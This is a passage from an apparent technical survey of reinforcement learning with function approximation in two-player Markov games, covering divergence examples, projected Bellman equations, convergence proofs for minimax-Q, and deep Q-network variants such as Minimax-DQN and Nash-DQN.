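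A small residual also limits the error in the Q-values. Lagoudakis and Parr prove that if the residual is at most ε for every state and pair of actions, every Q-value is within ε/(1 − γ) of its correct value. The resulting policy does at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than an optimal one. But using these bounds requires knowing the largest residual over the whole game, which Lagoudakis and Parr call essentially impossible to compute in large state spaces. Training reduces only an average over the states that the learner visits.

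Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, prove convergence for a single learner that estimates values with a weighted sum of features. If each step uses the shortest available gradient vector and a suitable step size, the weights have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a stationary point, where the loss has no downhill direction. The proof doesn't require the Bellman operator to remain a contraction after the features restrict the possible values, but the alternative method of repeatedly applying the operator and refitting the weights depends on that condition. A stationary point may not be the best solution, because the max in the target makes the loss nonconvex.

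Lee and Yang's proof does not carry over directly to games with mixed strategies. With a max, the loss is piecewise quadratic. The value of a 2 by 2 game with a mixed equilibrium is a ratio, the determinant divided by a combination of the four payoffs, so the pieces are no longer quadratic.

Residual minimization also tends to be slow, and Lee and Yang say it is often less efficient in practice than dynamic programming. One reason may be that successive states usually look alike, so ∇Q(s,a,b;w) and γ∇val Q(s';w) nearly cancel. In the soccer example, subtracting 0.9 times the features at s' (1 and 0.25) from the features at s (1 and 0.5) leaves 0.1 and 0.275. The full-gradient step therefore reduces the error by only 0.0086, about a third of the reduction from the semi-gradient step.

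Random transitions cause a more basic problem for the full gradient. Suppose actions a and b lead with equal probability to a next state worth +1 or to one worth −1, with reward 0 and γ = 0.9. The correct Q(s,a,b) is 0. When all values are correct, the error is 0.9 half the time and −0.9 the other half. Semi-gradient steps cancel on average, so the values stay correct on average. The full gradient also lowers the value of the good next state whenever it occurs and raises the value of the bad one, so both move away from their correct values.

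This happens because the average squared error from one sampled next state equals the squared Bellman residual plus the variance of the target, and the method reduces both. To remove the bias, the learner needs at least two independent next states from the same state and actions. A simulator can supply these, but ordinary play seldom does. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the bias by averaging the target over several next states. If the rules of the game involve no randomness, a learner with a joint Q-function has no such bias. A learner with own-action values still has it if the opponent randomizes, because the reward and next state then depend on the opponent's random choice.

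### Three ways to couple two players' values

The discussion so far has assumed a single joint Q-function. Two players can share one function or train separate ones, and this choice determines how an error in one player's values spreads to the other's.

In a zero-sum game, player 2's values are the negatives of player 1's, so one joint network can serve both players, and solving one matrix game gives both strategies. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends deep Q-learning to two players in this way. *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* (2021) builds on that algorithm, using a network that takes a state and outputs the whole payoff matrix.

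Each player can also keep its own copy of the Q-function, as in the version of minimax-Q that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes. If both copies use the same features, start with all weights at zero and train on the same moves, their errors and weights are always exact opposites. Two neural networks with different random starting weights do not have this symmetry, so the players may solve slightly different matrix games.

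Two joint networks are unavoidable when the rewards are not opposed. Player 1 trains Q1(s,a,b;w₁), player 2 trains Q2(s,a,b;w₂), and the value of the next state for player 1 is

V1(s') = Σ_a Σ_b x(a) y(b) Q1(s',a,b;w₁)

where x and y are an equilibrium of the game with payoff matrices Q1(s') and Q2(s'). Player 1's target therefore depends on player 2's weights. Suppose Q1(s') is the 2 by 2 matrix above. If player 2's network rates left higher than right in both rows, player 2 plays left, player 1 replies with top, and V1(s') is 3. If a small error in w₂ reverses that ranking, player 2 plays right, player 1 replies with bottom, and V1(s') falls to 2.

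The full gradient is also harder to compute in general-sum games. In a zero-sum game, small changes in player 2's mixture y have no first-order effect on player 1's payoff, because y already minimizes that payoff. In a general-sum game, player 2 maximizes a different payoff, so the change in y also contributes to the gradient. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (2016) instead trains a network that represents the players' strategies as well as their Q-functions. Its loss is a sum of Bellman residuals, and a small enough sum guarantees a weak form of approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper leaves games with simultaneous moves to future work.

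With two own-action networks, the players' values never appear in each other's formulas. Player 1 updates q1(s,a;w₁) with the target

r + γ max_a' q1(s',a';w₁)

and player 2 does the same with its own actions and reward. Player 2's weights affect player 1 only through the data, because they determine which action b player 2 chooses, and b affects r and s'. While both learn, each therefore keeps changing the other's problem.

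### Grid soccer with 900 weights

Lagoudakis and Parr considered the semi-gradient version of minimax-Q in 2002 and decided against it. They wrote that it would have the same guarantees of stability and performance as ordinary Q-learning with function approximation, "that is, essentially none." It would also have to solve a linear program for every sampled move, as Littman's learner did.

They adapted least-squares policy iteration instead, a method they had designed for single learners. The method starts from a fixed set of recorded moves. For the current policy, it solves a system of linear equations for the weights at which the average semi-gradient update is zero, so it needs no learning rate. It then solves a matrix game at each recorded next state to get a new policy, and repeats with the same data. It still solves many linear programs, but it took only about eight rounds on the 8 by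 8 grid.

Lagoudakis and Parr used 36 features for each of the 25 action pairs, or 900 weights in all. The features describe the players relative to each other and to the goal: how far the attacker is from scoring, whether the attacker has a free path, and where a nearby defender stands. Lagoudakis and Parr always learned from the attacker's side and negated the weights for the defender.

Lagoudakis and Parr trained policies for a game on a 4 by 4 grid, using data from up to 500 games between players who moved at random, at most 40,000 moves in total. They computed the optimal player exactly, matched it against each learned policy in a tournament of 1,000 games, and repeated the experiment 20 times. More data improved the policies, but Lagoudakis and Parr noted that approximation errors might keep the policies from matching the optimal player. In a simpler game between a router and a server,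 where the state was the length of a queue, players learned with 16 weights were indistinguishable from optimal ones after about 100 training episodes.

On an 8 by 8 grid, which has 201,600 combinations of state and actions, Lagoudakis and Parr used 1,400 features, at most 400,000 moves of random play and 10 repetitions. They built a benchmark player by fitting the same features to samples from every combination. The learned policies became strong after relatively few games, and they nearly matched the benchmark player when moved unchanged to a 40 by 40 grid. The policies transferred because the features use relative positions and scaled distances, which mean much the same on a grid of any size.

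The evidence is weaker on the large grids than on the small one. The benchmark player used the same features as the learned policies, so those features limited it in the same way. Lagoudakis and Parr judged its strength on the 40 by 40 grid only by watching it play. Even on the 4 by 4 grid, as in matching pennies, a good score against the optimal player does not prove that a policy is hard to exploit. Littman had trained new opponents to find such weaknesses, but Lagoudakis and Parr did not.

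## Why linear approximation can diverge or settle on the wrong values

The tabular proof assumes that each entry has its own parameter and that learning applies only the minimax Bellman operator, which is a contraction in the maximum norm. Neither assumption holds once entries share weights. The operator is still a contraction, but after each Bellman step the learner has to replace the result with the closest function its features can represent, and this replacement can undo the step's reduction in error.

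### Two steps that shrink different errors

"Closest" here means the smallest average squared error, weighted by how often each entry appears in the data. Finding this best fit is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, so it never increases an error measured this way. The Bellman step never increases the largest error. But the projection can increase the largest error, and the Bellman step can increase the weighted squared error.

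Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example in 1996 with two states and a single learner that has one action. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself forever. All rewards are 0, so both correct values are 0. The learner has one weight w and a feature equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so its estimates are w and 2w. Both estimates are exactly correct when w = 0.

Suppose w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Both states lead to state 2, so the Bellman step gives both the value 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If both states count equally in the data, the best fit to these values is w = 1.08.

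| | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Largest error | Square root of summed squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| After the Bellman step | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.55 |
| After the best fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.41 |

The Bellman step reduces the largest error but increases the squared error, and the best fit then reduces the squared error but increases the largest error. Each round of these two steps increases both errors by 8%.

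The semi-gradient update can fail in the same way. Suppose the learner updates only at state 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the estimate is w, so the error is 0.8w and the new weight is 1.08w. After 100 updates, the weight is about 2,200 times its initial value. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it, because every update that raises the value of state 1 raises the value of state 2 by twice as much.

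The example is also a Markov game whose opponent has only one action. The matrix-game value is then the max over the agent's actions, so minimax-Q with these features diverges too. Every single-agent counterexample is therefore also a counterexample for two players. A single-agent convergence proof may not extend to two players, because it may use properties of the max that the matrix-game value lacks.

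### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which is data generated by a policy other than the one being evaluated. In the one-weight example, removing any one of the three stops the weight from growing.

If each state has its own weight, the learner has a table, which converges. Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is 0, so each update at state 1 shrinks w by 10%. With on-policy data, the learner updates the states that play visits, which means state 1 once and state 2 from then on. An update at state 2 has the target 1.8w and the estimate 2w, so it multiplies w by 0.96. The weight grows on average only if more than a third of the updates happen at state 1.

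*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result for a learner that evaluates the policy that generates its data. With linear features, the semi-gradient update converges to the only value function on which the learner can settle.

Baird's 1995 example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, but the learner samples all six equally often, and the weights grow without bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts this with TD-Gammon, Tesauro's successful backgammon program, which used the first two but learned on-policy from its own games. The survey states that any two of the three are safe together, but this is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recommends on-policy training for better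 convergence but also cites an example in which it diverges.

Q-learning is off-policy by design. Its target assumes the best action in the next state, while the data include exploratory actions. In minimax-Q, the target assumes that both players will play an equilibrium of the estimated game, while the data come from whatever they actually did. Player 1 cannot close this gap alone, because player 2 chooses half of the actions. (An opponent that is itself learning causes a further kind of instability.)

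### The projected Bellman equation

If a linear Q-learner does settle, its average update must be zero there. For linearly independent features and data that cover every state and action, this is equivalent to the projected Bellman equation,

Q = Π(TQ)

where T is the Bellman operator and Π is the best fit within the features. A solution is a function that comes back unchanged after one Bellman step and one fit. It need not equal the optimal Q-function, because the fit can discard part of every Bellman step.

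Two common methods look for such a solution. Projected value iteration does the full Bellman step and then the full fit, as in the table above. Linear Q-learning takes a small step in a related direction after each observed move. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives two single-agent examples in which one method converges and the other diverges. Both examples use a discount factor of 0.9 and zero rewards, so the correct weight is 0.

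In the first example, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 2, their features are 1 and −10, and 99% of the data come from state 1. Projected value iteration multiplies the weight by about −4 each round, so the weight diverges, switching sign each time. Linear Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 brings the weight to 0 in one step, and it also converges with any smaller rate.

The other example has one state that leads back to itself and a single feature equal to 10. Projected value iteration multiplies the weight by 0.9 each round and converges. Linear Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 multiplies it by −4 and diverges. This is weaker evidence against Q-learning, because any learning rate below 0.2 would make it converge. With one weight and one action, Q-learning can diverge where value iteration converges only if the learning rate is too large. *Understanding the theoretical properties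 of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example with at least two actions in which value iteration converges but the averaged Q-learning update pushes the weights away from the solution, which a smaller learning rate would not prevent.

A learner with a target network does projected value iteration if it keeps the target weights fixed until the other weights have fully adjusted. In Lee and Lim's first example, this would make a convergent learner diverge. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) uses projected value iteration as its benchmark for this reason, and its single-agent convergence proofs assume that the update contracts no matter how the greedy actions switch.

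### Missing solutions and too many solutions

The projected Bellman equation may have no solution at all. Consider one state with two actions, both of which pay 1 and lead back to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value of each action is 10. Let the features be 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, and let the learner choose action 1 in 90% of its moves, whatever its estimates are. For positive w the best estimate in the next state is 2w, and the average update is proportional to

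0.9 (1 + 1.8w − w) + 0.1 × 2 (1 + 1.8w − 2w) = 1.1 + 0.68w

For negative w, the best estimate is w and the average update is proportional to 1.1 − 0.31w. The average update is always positive in both cases, so the weight rises forever and no solution exists.

If both actions give a reward of −1 instead, the constant 1.1 becomes −1.1 and there are two solutions, at about w = 1.62 and w = −3.55. The weight diverges if it starts above 1.62 and settles at −3.55 if it starts below. At −3.55, the estimated action values are about −3.5 and −7.1, but the correct value of each is −10.

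Mehta and Meyn (2026) prove in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that a single-agent problem with one weight can have one solution, two or none if the training policy ignores the current estimates. They also study training policies that mostly choose the action with the best current estimate. In the one-state example with a reward of 1, such a learner would mostly choose action 2 whenever w is positive, and its weight would settle near 5. It would value action 2 correctly at about 10 and undervalue action 1 at about 5, but it would rarely choose action 1.

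Meyn proved in 2024 that, under a suitable training policy, the weights in linear Q-learning stay bounded for any features. The policy sometimes picks an action at random. Otherwise, it scales down the value estimates when the weights are large, then chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its scaled estimate. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, add a rate at which the expected squared size of the weights shrinks to a bounded region. Their proof needs no target network, replay buffer or penalty on large weights, but it does not show that the weights settle on fixed values. They do prove that a lookup table trained with a similar policy converges to the optimal values.

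Mehta and Meyn show that nothing stronger than this holds in general. The learner converges to one of finitely many solutions when it has one weight, but it may cycle forever with two weights and behave in more complicated ways with more.

Linear Q-learning can settle on the wrong values even when its features can represent the true Q-function exactly. Mehta and Meyn built a problem with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.75, in which the learner minimizes cost. One of its two features is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are correct. The other is the Q-function of the same problem with different costs. When the learner trains mostly on the actions it currently estimates to be best, the projected Bellman equation has a second solution close to (0, 1), which is stable under small disturbances. Under the published costs and transition probabilities, the policy at this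 second solution has a cost of 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

The experiment consisted of 500 runs of 5,000 steps, with a starting point chosen so that roughly half of the runs would reach each solution. The recommended remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best policy. Switching to the full-gradient method would not help, because the Bellman residual also has two local minima in this problem. Training with completely random actions leads to the right solution here, though no theory explains why. In the one-state example above, choosing the two actions equally often would still leave the equation without a solution when the reward is 1.

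Lim and Lee found that the amount of exploration can change how many solutions the equation has. Their learner has one state, two actions and one weight. It usually takes the action with the higher estimated value but picks at random with probability ε. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, the equation has no solution, one or several, depending on ε. In another example, with rewards of −0.1 and −0.78, Q-learning converges to the only solution when ε is below about 0.1, and that solution gives the worse policy. Above that threshold, a solution with the optimal policy also appears, but Q-learning cannot settle there because the update pushes the weight away from it.

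These results are all for a single agent, but the failures can also occur in two-player games, since each problem is also a game with a passive opponent. The boundedness proofs do not automatically carry over, because they rely on a training policy that follows the current estimates. In a game, the opponent's actions would presumably have to follow them as well.

### Remedies and their price

**Restricted sampling.** *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), which Melo and colleagues first published in 2008, proves that linear Q-learning converges for one agent under a condition on the training policy. For any weights, the average squared estimate of the actions in the data must exceed γ² times the average squared estimate of the greedy actions. In the one-state example, if p is the share of moves in which the learner chooses action 2, the condition for positive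 w is 1 + 3p > 0.81 × 4, so p has to exceed about 0.75. (The actual threshold for stability is two thirds, so the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary.)

The condition in effect requires the training policy to resemble every greedy policy that the weights might produce. Mehta and Meyn call such conditions very difficult to verify. In a game, the natural counterpart would also restrict the opponent's behavior.

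Reweighting the data has a similar effect without changing how the learner plays. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability to the mismatch between the two norms. They weight the recorded moves so that each counts in proportion to how often the evaluated policy would make it, with future moves discounted by β. With exact weights, the combined step contracts by a factor of γ/√β for any β between γ² and 1. In the table above, β = 0.9 reduces the weight of state 1 from 50% to 5%, because play soon leaves state 1 for good. Each round then multiplies w by 0.91 instead of 1.08.

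The method requires data on every state and action the policy reaches, and the weights must also be estimated. It also applies only to a fixed policy. If both players' policies are fixed, a game reduces to this case, with the pair of actions treated as a single action. The proof no longer applies once the learner's target uses a max or a matrix-game value.

Regularization adds a penalty on large weights, which subtracts ηw from the error-driven part of each update, where η sets the strength of the penalty. When the learner updates only at state 1 in the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example, any η above 0.8 stops the weight from growing. Lim and Lee prove that, for one agent with any fixed sampling distribution, a large enough η gives the equation a unique solution and makes Q-learning converge to it. With suitably scaled features, η above 3 is enough.

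The penalty changes the equation that the learner solves. Suppose a single state has one action, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and one feature equal to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value is 10, but the learner with penalty coefficient η converges to 1/(0.1 + η), which is about 0.48 for η = 2. A table would need no penalty here, but a penalty large enough to guarantee convergence for all features can distort values this much.

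*Periodic Regularized Q-Learning* (Yang, Lim and Lee, 2026) combines the penalty with a target that changes only periodically, and gives finite-time convergence bounds for one agent. It includes examples in which the algorithm fails if either the penalty or the periodic target is missing. If the absolute values of each entry's features add up to at most 1, η above 2 makes the fitted Bellman step a contraction in the maximum norm. This part of the argument uses only the fact that the max never changes by more than its inputs do. The matrix-game value has the same property, so the contraction should carry over to two players, although the paper proves it for one.

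A fit that only takes averages cannot increase the largest error. Suppose each estimate is a weighted average of stored numbers, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and the learner computes each stored number as an average of Bellman targets. The Bellman step contracts in the maximum norm and neither averaging step increases the largest error, so the whole procedure contracts. The simplest case is grouping neighboring soccer positions into blocks that share an entry. The Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example does not meet these conditions, because its feature of 2 turns an error of 1 in the weight into an error of 2 in the value of state 2.

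Gordon introduced such averagers for single-agent problems in 1995, and Lagoudakis and Parr note that the result carries over immediately to Markov games. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends the idea to infinitely many features for a single agent that learns from one continuous run of experience. After n steps, the estimation error is proportional to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

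Averages only interpolate between stored numbers, so they cannot represent a value higher than all of them. If averaging changes entries of the optimal Q-function by up to e, the learner's final values can be off by as much as e/(1 − γ), because the remaining error is at most e plus γ times itself. With γ = 0.9, an unavoidable averaging error of 0.05 can grow to 0.5.

### What holds for two players

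Lagoudakis and Parr found one kind of game in which ordinary linear features are safe. In their "opt-out" game, play moves along a chain of states that neither player can influence except by ending the game. In each state, both players simultaneously choose to continue or take one of several exits, and the payoff depends on both choices. For example, two business partners may have buy-out clauses that could force a sale if both exercise them at once.

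The proof splits the Bellman step into two parts. Moving one step along the chain is an average over next states, and it shrinks errors by a factor of γ in the squared norm weighted by how often the chain visits each state. The best fit does not expand errors in that norm if the learner's data come from the chain. Between the two, the players solve a matrix game, in which the entry for actions a and b is

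P(s,a,b) R(s,a,b) + (1 − P(s,a,b)) V(s)

where P is the probability that the game ends, R is the exit payoff and V(s) is the value of continuing. If V(s) changes by d, no entry changes by more than d, and so neither does the matrix-game value. Because the value in a state depends only on V in that same state, this step can't expand the error in any weighted squared norm.

All the steps therefore use the same norm, and the combined step is a contraction. Semi-gradient learning of state values converges to a solution with at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the error of the best possible fit, or about 2.3 times for γ = 0.9. In a general Markov game, the players' actions determine which states they visit, so the weighting would have to change whenever the policies do, and the proof no longer applies.

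For general games, Lagoudakis and Parr give only their residual bound, which permits large losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a residual of 0.1 allows each Q-value to be wrong by as much as 1 and the policy's guaranteed return to fall as much as 2 short of optimal. In grid soccer, where a goal is worth 1 to one side and −1 to the other, 2 is the difference between scoring immediately and conceding immediately.

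Lagoudakis and Parr note that a refinement multiplies the bound by γ, which lowers 2 to 1.8, and that the worst case can't be improved further because it already occurs with a single agent. At a solution of the projected Bellman equation, the residual is exactly the part of the Bellman step that the features cannot represent. (Many convergence proofs assume that this part is zero, a condition called Bellman completeness.)

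Two papers from 2025 offer convergence proofs for minimax-Q with linear features, but both proofs have gaps. Gautam and colleagues give a finite-time bound for their variant. Their proof replaces the term that pulls each estimate toward its target with a shrinking of the weights, which is valid only if the average of φφᵀ, the matrix of products between features, is the identity matrix. Even a plain table does not meet this condition without rescaling, because the diagonal of its average matrix shows how often each entry is visited.

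*Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks* (Zhan and Jin, 2025) studies a more concrete game. Jobs arrive at several servers and normally join the shortest queue. An attacker can send an arriving job to the longest queue instead, and a defender can protect the routing. Each action has a cost. The attacker's reward is the total number of jobs in the system, minus its own costs and plus the defender's. The queues have no maximum length, so the state space and the reward are both unbounded.

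Their theorem states that minimax-Q with linear features converges with probability 1 to a solution of the projected minimax Bellman equation. It assumes that the servers have enough total capacity, that the features grow no faster than exponentially with queue length, that the learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and that both players use fixed training policies that try every action and keep the queues stable. If correct, this theorem would be much more general than the opt-out theorem, because it allows the players' actions to affect the next state.

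But the printed proof does not establish the theorem. It splits the average update into a target part minus an estimate part, and shows that when the weights change by 1, the target part changes by at most γ and the estimate part by at most 1. The weights converge only if the estimate part changes by more than the target part, which requires a lower bound on the estimate part, and the proof gives only an upper bound. In the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example, with the features halved to 0.5 and 1 and updates only at state 1, a change of 1 in w changes the target part by 0.45 and the estimate part by 0.25. Both inequalities hold, but the weight still grows. That example isn't a queue, so the theorem may be true for queues, but proving it needs a different argument.

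Zhan and Jin simulated games with three and six servers, a discount factor of 0.9, and four or five features per server. Every run converged. The linear learners needed about 10,000 iterations, compared with about 2 million for a neural network trained on the same game. Their strategies agreed with the network's in 94.1% to 97.5% of cases, and their values differed from the network's by 4.3% to 8.2% on average. Nobody can compute the true equilibrium for this game, so the network serves as the benchmark, and these figures measure agreement between two approximations.

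## Deep Q-networks over joint actions

Zhan and Jin used a neural network as the benchmark for their linear learners. Networks are also a common choice when nobody knows which features a game needs, because they learn their own. Training a network still combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (the deadly triad), so it can diverge too. Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play Atari video games using a replay buffer and a target network, which make training more stable in practice, and called the result a deep Q-network (DQN). A joint-action DQN keeps both and replaces the max with the matrix-game value.

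### One round of training

Fan and colleagues proposed the joint-action version under the name Minimax-DQN. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, tested nearly the same algorithm as Nash-DQN. (Casgrain and colleagues gave that name to an unrelated method for continuous actions.) In the video game experiments, training repeats these steps:

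1. The network reads the state s and outputs Q(s,a,b;w) for every pair of actions at once, so its output is a payoff matrix. An Atari controller allows up to 18 actions, which makes up to 324 outputs.
2. An equilibrium solver computes a mixed strategy for each player from this matrix, and each player draws an action from its strategy. With a probability that shrinks during training, both players move at random instead.
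3. The learner stores the move (s, a, b, r, s') in the replay buffer, which has room for 100,000 moves.
4. The learner draws 128 moves at random from the buffer. For each one, the target network, an older copy with weights w⁻, outputs the payoff matrix of s'. The solver finds its value, and the target is y = r + γ val Q(s';w⁻), or just r if the game ended.
5. A gradient step changes w to reduce the squared errors [y − Q(s,a,b;w)]² over the batch.
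6. After every 1,000 updates, the learner copies w into w⁻.

Suppose the target network outputs the 2 by 2 matrix from the minimax-Q example, whose value is 1.5. If training has raised the largest entry from 3 to 4 in the current network, that network's matrix has value 1.6, but the targets use 1.5 until the current network's weights are next copied to the target network.

The gradient step treats y as a constant, so the learner doesn't have to differentiate the matrix-game value. Ties between optimal strategies can change the moves the players draw, but not the targets.

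The solver has to work on any matrix the network produces. Ding and colleagues compared several programs on random 6 by 6 matrices, and some failed on some matrices. The one they chose solved every matrix, taking about 1.5 milliseconds each on a laptop. An approximate iterative method was faster on large batches, but they found that inaccurate solutions hurt training, especially in long games.

The printed algorithm does one update per move, so 50,000 games of 300 moves require up to 1.9 billion matrix solutions, or about 33 days on a single processor at that speed. Ding and colleagues used a server with 192 processor cores and still list the solver's computing time as a limitation.

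### Why old moves stay valid

The buffer mixes moves from many stages of training, when both players behaved differently, but the stored moves are still valid. Once s, a and b are given, the rules of the game alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The opponent's policy affected how often b came up, but not what followed. The average target for a stored move is therefore exactly what the minimax Bellman operator gives for the target network's values.

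In matching pennies, the stored move "heads, heads, +1" remains accurate after the opponent changes strategy. A learner that records only its own actions stores "heads, +1", so the old samples in its buffer still give heads an average value of 0.4 after the opponent switches from 70% heads to 30%.

This advantage depends on one-step targets. A multi-step target includes later actions that the players chose under their old policies, so it no longer matches the minimax operator.

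Old data can also cause trouble because each situation's share of the buffer determines how much it counts in the fit, which affects the result once Q-values share weights. If the players stopped trying some action long ago, the buffer may hold no examples of it. In the video game experiments, the buffer holds roughly the last 330 of 50,000 games.

Fan and colleagues give another reason for the buffer. Successive moves in a game are similar, so a batch of them would estimate the average gradient poorly. Random draws from a large buffer are nearly independent, which makes the estimate less noisy.

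### What a frozen target changes

If the network fits the targets fully before w is next copied into w⁻, each round between copies is one step of projected value iteration.

Freezing the target can greatly slow divergence without preventing it. In the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example, when both states count equally, ordinary semi-gradient learning with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 1.02 per update on average, or by about 400 million over 1,000 updates. If the target is instead frozen and copied only every 1,000 updates, the weight settles at 1.08 times its old value before each copy, so it still grows without bound, but much more slowly.

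The remedy is a function class that can represent the result of the Bellman step. If the network can fit the targets exactly in every state, one round is a step of ordinary value iteration and shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Fan and colleagues interpret the target network this way.

The period for which the target is frozen is chosen by trial and error. In *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, Lee, Park and Lee (2025) trained single-agent DQNs on a pole-balancing task, copying the online network to the target every 1, 10, 100, 200 or 500 updates. A period of 10 worked best. After rough tuning on two other small control tasks, they chose periods of 50 and 500.

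They also tried training the target network by gradient descent to follow the current one. This was slightly less sensitive to its settings and reached similar scores overall, but it often learned quickly before its performance collapsed. Their convergence proofs apply only when the values are stored in a table.

### The theorem for Minimax-DQN

Fan and colleagues analyze an idealized version of Minimax-DQN that runs for K rounds. In each round, the learner draws n fresh samples, computes targets from the previous round's network and finds the network that fits them best. At the end, player 1 plays the equilibrium strategy of the final network. The theorem bounds how much player 1 loses, on average over some distribution of states and actions, when player 2 answers with a best response. In the simplest case, the bound is

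C φ γ/(1 − γ)² · |A| |B| (log n)^c n^(−p/(2p+d)) + 4 γ^(K+1) R/(1 − γ)²

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions, d is the number of coordinates that describe a state, R is the largest possible reward, and C and c are constants. The number p measures how smoothly the fitted functions vary with the state, and φ measures how well the data cover the game.

The second term is the algorithmic error, which comes from stopping after K rounds. It shrinks by a factor of γ per round, as in tabular value iteration. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it falls below 0.1 after 78 rounds.

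The first term is the statistical error, which comes from fitting a network to limited data and does not shrink with more rounds. With p = 1, and ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving this error takes about 16 times as many samples when the state has two coordinates and about 4,000 times as many when it has ten. The constant C is unspecified, so the theorem doesn't determine how many samples a particular game needs.

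The proof first bounds the error in a single round. A larger network can get closer to the target function, but it also fits more of the noise, so the theorem lets the network grow with n at a rate that balances the two. The proof then adds up the errors over the rounds. In the single-agent version, the total is at most 2φγ/(1 − γ)² times the worst single-round error, plus the algorithmic error. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180φ, which is at least 180 because φ is never below 1.

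The idealizations remove most of what makes deep Q-learning difficult. They replace the replay buffer with independent draws from one fixed distribution, although in practice the buffer's contents depend on the learner's changing play. They also assume that the learner finds the best possible fit in every round, although a network's loss is nonconvex and gradient steps may stop at a worse fit. They require a sparse network, with most weights equal to zero.

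The proof also assumes approximate Bellman completeness, meaning that applying a Bellman step to any network in the class gives a function that another network in the class can closely match. Fan and colleagues show that this holds if the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, because averaging over next states smooths out the corners that the matrix-game value creates.

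The Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example violates this assumption. Starting from a weight of 1, the best fit differs from the result of the Bellman step by 0.72 in state 1 and 0.36 in state 2, and both errors grow with the weight. So the theorem does not show that DQN's two devices cure the instability of linear Q-learning, because its assumption excludes such cases.

The last assumption is that the data cover the states and actions the two players could reach, however they play. If some of these are much more common in play than in the data, φ is huge or infinite. The data must also cover anything an opponent could do to exploit player 1.

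### Training close to the starting weights

*An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* analyzes single semi-gradient steps without assuming perfect fits. The learner uses no replay buffer or target network, and it learns from one continuous run of play in which both players follow fixed policies. If a step takes the weights outside a ball around their random starting values, the learner moves them back into it.

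The proof relies on the fact that in a very wide network, tiny changes to all the weights together are enough to change the output substantially. Inside the ball, the network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, with the gradients at the starting weights as its features. The theorem is in effect about linear Q-learning with a very large number of random features.

Under the assumptions of this analysis, the average squared distance from the solution of the projected minimax equation shrinks roughly as 1/T over T steps, apart from a term proportional to 1/√m for a network with m units per layer. Earlier analyses of neural Q-learning for one agent gave a rate of 1/√T without extra assumptions. The activation function has to be smooth, which rules out the rectified linear units that Ding and colleagues used.

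The result relies on an assumption about the data, a two-player counterpart of the condition that Melo and colleagues used. For every change in the weights, the average squared change in value at the actions in the data must exceed γ² times the average squared change at the actions the players would choose, whatever weights determine those choices.

This condition is hard to meet. In a table, every pair of actions would have to account for more than γ² of the moves in its state, or 81% if γ = 0.9, which two pairs can't both do. With 25 pairs sampled evenly, γ would have to be below 0.2. The same limits apply to a network wide enough to set the value of every state and action pair separately. The theorem is therefore useful only if γ is small or the features tie the actions closely together.

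The target also differs from the one in Minimax-DQN in that it allows only pure strategies, as if player 2 saw player 1's move before replying. The condition on the data combines player 1's action under one set of weights with player 2's action under another. This combination also works for mixed equilibrium strategies, so the proof may extend to simultaneous moves, but the paper does not show this.

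### Nash-DQN in small games

Neither theorem covers Nash-DQN as Ding and colleagues ran it, with changing policies, limited gradient steps and a network of ordinary size. They prove a guarantee for related tabular algorithms, which explore by overestimating the value of rarely tried actions, but the evidence for the network version is experimental.

They also tested a variant, Nash-DQN with exploiter, that trains a second joint-action network on the question of how player 2 can best respond to player 1's current strategy μ. Its target is

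r + γ min_b Σ_a μ(a|s') Q̃(s',a,b;ψ⁻)

where Q̃ is the exploiter's network and ψ⁻ are its frozen weights. During training, player 1 plays its equilibrium strategy and player 2 plays the exploiter's best response, which leads the game into situations that player 1 handles badly. The main network keeps the same update as before. It can learn from these games, even though player 2 is not playing an equilibrium, because stored joint moves are valid whatever the opponent was doing.

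The comparison included four older methods, all of which use a single-agent DQN to learn best responses:

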